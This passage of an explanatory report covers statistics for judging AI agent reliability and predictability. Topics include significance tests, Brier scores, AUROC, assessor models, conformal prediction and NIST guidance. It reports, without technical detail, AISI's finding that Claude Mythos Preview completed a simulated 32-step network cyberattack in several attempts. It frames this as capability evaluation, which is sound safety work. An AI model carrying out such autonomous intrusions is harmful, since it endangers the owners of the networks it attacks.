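If one agent succeeds in all ten runs and another in seven, the first may not be more reliable. Chance could easily explain the difference, as with the "clear" and "purge" requests, which had the same counts. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if both agents had the same success rate. In that case, the three failures would be equally likely to fall on any three of the 20 runs, and the probability that all three would be the second agent's is C(10, 3)/C(20, 3), or 10.5%. The opposite result, with all three failures from the first agent, is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.21.

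If the first agent succeeds in all ten runs, the second would need to fail at least five of its ten for the p-value to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 (four failures give 0.087 and five give 0.033). An agent with a 70% success rate fails that often in only 15% of ten-run tests, so comparing it with an agent that never fails would miss a real 30-point difference 85% of the time. Twenty runs of each agent help a lot, since 20 successes against 14 give a p-value of 0.02.

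Similar systems are also hard to tell apart in bigger evaluations. In January, METR (2026) wrote that the error bars on its time horizons had historically been a factor of about two in each direction. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models, but METR still thought it made little sense to care whether a model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

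### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test whether AI systems can carry out a 32-step cyberattack, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later received a newer version of the same model, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

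The apparent doubling of the success rate is not statistically significant (Fisher's test, p = 0.37). Based on the Wilson limits for each checkpoint, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 12 points in favour of the older checkpoint to 60 points in favour of the newer one, so the result doesn't show that they are equally good either. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%, AISI would need more than 40 attempts with each checkpoint.

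The comparison also assumes that only the model changed. Both tests used the same 32-step attack, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the original evaluation of this range as using a standard agent that alternates reasoning with tool use and has common hacking tools. But AISI's report on the newer checkpoint does not specify whether the harness, tools and prompts were the same. Any change to them could have contributed to the difference.

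Other results make a real improvement more likely than these two counts do alone. The newer checkpoint also completed AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, but the older one had not completed it. If the older one also had ten attempts, combining the results from both networks gives a p-value of about 0.07. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview from a "much stronger" April version. The evidence suggests that the newer checkpoint is better, but does not establish that it completes "The Last Ones" twice as often.

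One genuine success is enough to show that Mythos Preview can complete the attack, so the small number of attempts and the uncertain comparison don't affect that finding. AISI concludes that the model can attack at least small, poorly defended networks once someone has given it access. AISI cannot say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

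For an attacker who can keep trying, the difference between a 30% and a 60% success rate may not matter much. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 83% at the lower rate and 99% at the higher one. On a defended network, however, a failed attempt might alert the defenders, who could then block further attempts.

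## What evidence would support a claim of predictability?

An evaluator can directly test whether anyone can forecast an agent's behaviour in new conditions by writing down the forecasts first and then checking them against what the agent does. Repeating a familiar prompt cannot show this, because the conditions are not new.

### A forecasting test, step by step

For the deletion agent, the test could go like this:

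1. Name the range of conditions. It might be every deletion request that employees sent in the last three months, including those where someone had confirmed the deletion and the agent should go ahead.
2. Draw conditions from that range at random, leaving out any that the forecaster has already watched the agent handle.
3. Before running anything, write down the probability that the agent will succeed in each condition, where success means following the confirmation rule.
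4. Run the agent, grade the outcomes and score the forecasts.
5. Compare the score with that of a simple baseline, such as the same forecast for every condition.

The result applies to the whole range of cases because the tested cases are drawn from it at random. The forecasts have to be made before the outcomes are known, because almost any outcome looks foreseeable to someone who already knows it.

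The usual score is the Brier score, averaged over all the conditions. If the forecast for condition i is qᵢ, and the outcome yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score over n conditions is

BS = (1/n) × Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)².

A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who forecasts 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Suppose an agent succeeds in ten out of ten runs, so an evaluator forecasts a 90% chance of success in each of 20 new conditions. The agent succeeds in 14 of them. Each success adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each failure adds 0.9², or 0.81, so the average score is (14 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81)/20 = 0.25. Forecasting 50% throughout, which requires no knowledge of the agent, would have scored the same. Forecasting 70% throughout would have scored better, at 0.21.

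For a constant forecast q and an observed share of successes s, the Brier score equals (q − s)² + s(1 − s). In the example, 0.04 of the evaluator's score comes from overconfidence. The other 0.21 is the lowest score possible when every condition gets the same forecast.

The comparison with 70% is unfair if someone chose that number after seeing the results, so the baseline has to be set before the test. It could be the agent's success rate in an earlier random sample from the same range.

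Forecasts can be scored with only one run per condition. If the agent's chance of success in a condition is p, a forecast of q has an expected squared error of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p. Forecasters therefore do best on average by stating the probability they believe, even though one run isn't enough to determine p. Scoring rules with this property are called proper.

A forecaster can get a low Brier score without knowing when an agent will fail. If the agent succeeds in 99% of conditions, forecasting a 99% chance of success for every condition scores about 0.01 without identifying a single failure in advance. The overall success rate may be all the owner needs, and predicting it accurately is a real achievement if the conditions are new. But someone who claims to know when the agent will fail has to score better than that constant forecast.

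### Calibration and discrimination

Rabanser and colleagues judged agents' stated confidence by its calibration and discrimination, which can be measured for any forecaster. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, the average gap between forecast and success rate across groups of similar forecasts, weighted by group size.

Researchers often measure discrimination with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means every success had a higher forecast than every failure.

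Suppose the 20 conditions are ten short requests and ten long ones, and the agent handles nine of the short ones and five of the long ones correctly.

| Forecast for short requests | Forecast for long requests | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.33 | 0.74 |

The forecaster who always says 70% is calibrated but does not discriminate between the requests. The forecaster who says 50% and 10% ranks the requests as well as anyone in the table, but has the worst Brier score because both numbers are far too low. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination, because earlier results would show that "50%" from this forecaster means about 90%. Improving discrimination requires information about how the conditions differ.

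With good forecasts of both kinds, an owner can make good use of the agent even if it is unreliable overall, by restricting it to conditions where it is likely to work. Giving it only the short requests would cut its failure rate from 30% to 10%, but the owner would have to handle the other half of the requests some other way. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "validity envelope" for the largest set of conditions where expected performance is high enough and forecasts of it are accurate enough.

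Twenty conditions are too few to confirm that the forecaster who separates short from long requests is better than the one who says 70%. Their scores differ by 0.04, and the standard error of that difference is also about 0.04. If the difference is real, an evaluator would need about 130 conditions for an 80% chance of detecting it. Twenty conditions are enough to cast doubt on a forecast of 90% throughout, because an agent with a 90% success rate in every condition would succeed in 14 or fewer of the 20 only about 1% of the time.

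### Programs that forecast another model's success

People do not seem good at predicting how language models will perform. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 online challenge in which participants predicted GPT-4's performance only marginally better than random guessing. Researchers have therefore trained separate programs, called assessors, that read a question and estimate the probability that a given model will answer it correctly.

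*PredictaBoard* is a benchmark for pairs of a model and an assessor. Its first version covers 41 models, including three versions of GPT-4o. For each model, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained 12 simple assessors on part of MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions, and tested them on other questions from the same set. The assessors' only input was a numerical summary of each question's text. Most of the 492 pairs did about as well as a random or constant forecast, and only a few reached an AUROC near 0.7.

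Another measure was the share of questions left after an assessor had screened out enough of them to bring the model's error rate below a set limit. With a limit of 20%, the best pairs of model and assessor kept a good share, which is unsurprising because the most accurate model was already right 75% of the time. With a limit of 10%, the share fell drastically, and with limits stricter than 5% it was close to zero for every assessor. Results were weaker again on BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark the assessors had not trained on. Different pairs did best there, so success on familiar questions was a poor guide to which assessor would transfer.

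Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, gave their assessor more meaningful information. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field or understanding of other people's beliefs. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale and estimated how hard each answer would be to guess. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low.

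For each of 15 models, they trained an assessor on these 19 numbers and compared it with two other assessors. One was a small Llama model trained on the text of the questions, and the other used word embeddings, which represent the meaning of words as lists of numbers. The table gives average AUROCs, weighted toward the more accurate models.

| Questions in the test | Demand scales | Trained Llama | Word embeddings |
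|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

A forecast based only on a model's average accuracy would have an AUROC of 0.5 in every row. On familiar tasks, the demand scales were no better than the trained Llama at telling successes from failures, though their calibration error was smaller (1 percentage point against 4). The scales had an advantage on unfamiliar tasks, where the embeddings failed. For GPT-4o, the embeddings were worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.40.

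Even with the demand scales, forecasts got worse as the questions moved further from the training material, much more for some models than others. The AUROC for GPT-4o fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, while the AUROC for o1, an early reasoning model, fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the training questions, which missed some combinations of demands and included few questions hard enough for the best models. They expect broader coverage to restore the accuracy seen on familiar tasks, but this is still a hypothesis.

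The questions, rather than the assessors, probably explain part of the difference from *PredictaBoard*. Sixty-three tasks that vary widely in difficulty are easier to rank than questions from one benchmark, and even the word embeddings reached 0.81 on the familiar tasks. Similarly, a forecaster for the deletion agent could get a high AUROC on requests ranging from trivial to hopeless and still be unable to rank the ordinary ones in between.

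The general-scales work appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Microsoft's blog post about it, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting performance on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The 2025 preprint gives a similar number, 0.88, but as the AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. An AUROC of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of the forecasts were right, so a reader should check which measure the headline figure uses.

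### Newer attempts, and where they weaken

*LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (Shang, Tang and He, 2026) tested transfer between kinds of question more systematically. It used item response theory, which exam designers developed to estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. In the paper's version, the log-odds that model i answers question j correctly are αᵢ + uᵢ · φ(eⱼ). Here αᵢ is the model's general level, uᵢ lists its strengths on several hidden abilities, and φ(eⱼ) estimates from the question's text how much each ability matters. Because φ(eⱼ) is computed from text, the formula can forecast performance on a question that no model has answered.

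They fitted this formula separately in 11 scenarios, such as mathematics or facts from Wikipedia, and used each fit to forecast results in all 11. They then tested whether the forecasts could rank different models on the same question, and different questions for the same model. Both rankings worked well within a scenario. Across scenarios, the ranking of models sometimes carried over, but the AUROC for ranking questions fell much closer to 0.5.

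The owner of a single agent needs to rank questions to know which requests the agent will get wrong. Shang and colleagues report the 90th percentile of the AUROCs, so the forecasts were less accurate for most models than the published figures suggest. They conclude that such forecasts should not replace direct tests on representative data.

A model can also try to predict its own results. In *RPRA* (2026), models read a question and, before answering, predicted how another model would grade their answer. The accuracy of these predictions varied widely between datasets. Reasoning models were often more accurate, while smaller models typically did no better than random guessing, and sometimes worse.

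Most of this research is about forecasting whether a model can answer correctly, but in the case of the ten refusals, the agent can either delete or decline, and the owner wants to know which it will do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes assessors that account for tendencies as well as ability, such as a model's tendency to withhold answers it could give correctly or to answer confidently without the relevant knowledge. The design includes a test on whole datasets left out of training, the kind of test needed to support a claim about new conditions. Even a very high AUROC on exam-style questions is weak evidence that anyone could forecast what the deletion agent will do.

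### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns a forecaster's probabilities into sets of possible outcomes with a guaranteed error rate. The evaluator starts with n conditions whose outcomes are known and gives each a surprise score, for example one minus the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. For a guarantee of 90%, the evaluator sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. For a new condition, the set contains every outcome whose surprise score is no higher than the threshold.

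With 99 known conditions, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.6, the set contains every outcome with a forecast probability of at least 40%. The set therefore contains only "declines" when its forecast probability is 90%, but contains both "declines" and "deletes" when their probabilities are 55% and 45%.

The method guarantees that the set will contain the actual outcome at least 90% of the time if the new condition is exchangeable with the 99 known ones. Under that assumption, and ignoring ties, the new condition's surprise score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the forecasts are poor, but poor forecasts lead to more sets that contain both outcomes, which are always right but useless to the owner.

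Ten known conditions support only a modest guarantee. The chance that an eleventh is more surprising than all ten can be as high as 1/11, so the method cannot guarantee that its sets will contain the actual outcome more than 91% of the time unless every set includes every possible outcome.

The guarantee is also an average over the whole range. If 90% of requests are short and 10% are long, the sets could be right for every short request and wrong for every long one. Exchangeability fails when the provider updates the model, employees start asking for different things or an attacker chooses the requests. Conformal prediction therefore doesn't extend a forecast beyond the range of conditions that supplied the known cases.

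### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). According to NIST's summary of it, *New Report*, evaluators should state whether they are estimating benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on the particular questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its performance across the wider population of similar questions.

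Accuracy on the tested tasks and accuracy on the population of tasks have different error bars, even when the same runs produce both estimates. For the 90% agent in the effective-sample-size table, ten runs of each of ten tasks gave a standard error of 6.0 percentage points for the population and 2.4 points for those ten tasks alone. The larger figure includes the effect of chance in which tasks were selected for the test. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

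Keller and colleagues recommend considering generalized linear mixed models for this purpose. These treat the log-odds of a correct answer as the sum of the system's ability and a random effect for each question's difficulty. The mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did when applied to 22 language models on three benchmarks, but they require more assumptions about the data.

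Repeated trials can also show why results on two tasks with the same average score may not be equally predictable. The tested models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Results on the table problems varied more from question to question, but less when a model repeated the same question. A forecaster who learned which table problems are hard could therefore predict those results fairly well. Results on the arguments varied more between repeated attempts, and knowing the question does not remove that uncertainty.

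Generalized accuracy is an average over similar questions, so estimating it is not the same as forecasting individual outcomes. It also depends on which questions the evaluator defines as similar. Ten runs of one deletion request amount to a benchmark with a single question, so they can estimate only benchmark accuracy.

Other NIST work is relevant to parts of the forecasting test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft of preliminary, voluntary practices. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, a programme announced in July tests models on data that developers cannot see, so the questions are new to both the developers and the evaluator. In August, NIST (2026) announced TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing the effects of AI systems in real use.

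### How to word the claim

The examples below show what an evaluator could write about the deletion agent at four levels of evidence. The dates, version numbers and later results are invented.

Ten matching runs permit a statement of what happened:

> On 7 September 2026, agent version 2.1 declined an unconfirmed request to delete customer records in ten out of ten runs. All runs used the same prompt, tools, settings and starting database.

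If the evaluator fixed the number of runs beforehand, counted all of them and kept them independent, the same record also permits a statement about that condition:

> For this request and these settings, agent version 2.1 had a success rate of at least 74% on 7 September 2026 (one-sided 95% lower bound). We have not tested other wordings or other requests.

A claim about a range of requests needs a random sample from that range:

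> We drew 59 deletion requests at random from all those that employees sent between June and August 2026. Between 14 and 16 September, we ran agent version 2.1 once on each request, and it followed the confirmation rule in all 59. Its average success rate across all the deletion requests from June to August is at least 95% (one-sided 95% lower confidence bound).

This third wording supports a forecast of the average, so an owner could reasonably expect few failures among similar requests. It does not support predictions about which requests will fail, because the sample contained no failures.

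Suppose a later version of the agent makes more mistakes, but an evaluator has worked out where they tend to occur. A passed forecasting test would permit this:

> Between 21 and 25 September 2026, we tested agent version 2.2 on 200 new deletion requests, drawn at random from those that employees sent between June and August 2026. Before the runs, we wrote down a probability of success for each request and set a constant forecast of 85% for comparison. Our Brier score was 0.08, compared with 0.13 for the constant forecast (95% interval for the improvement: 0.02 to 0.08). The agent succeeded on 118 of the 120 requests for which we forecast at least 95%. These results apply only to version 2.2 and to requests of this kind. They do not cover requests written by attackers or failures too rare to appear in 200 requests.

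Version 2.2 is less reliable than version 2.1 appeared to be, but there is stronger evidence that someone can predict its behaviour. A claim of predictability includes the version number and dates because an update can change behaviour sharply, as happened between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 in the gamble study. After an update, the evaluator can write forecasts for a fresh sample and score them before repeating the claim.
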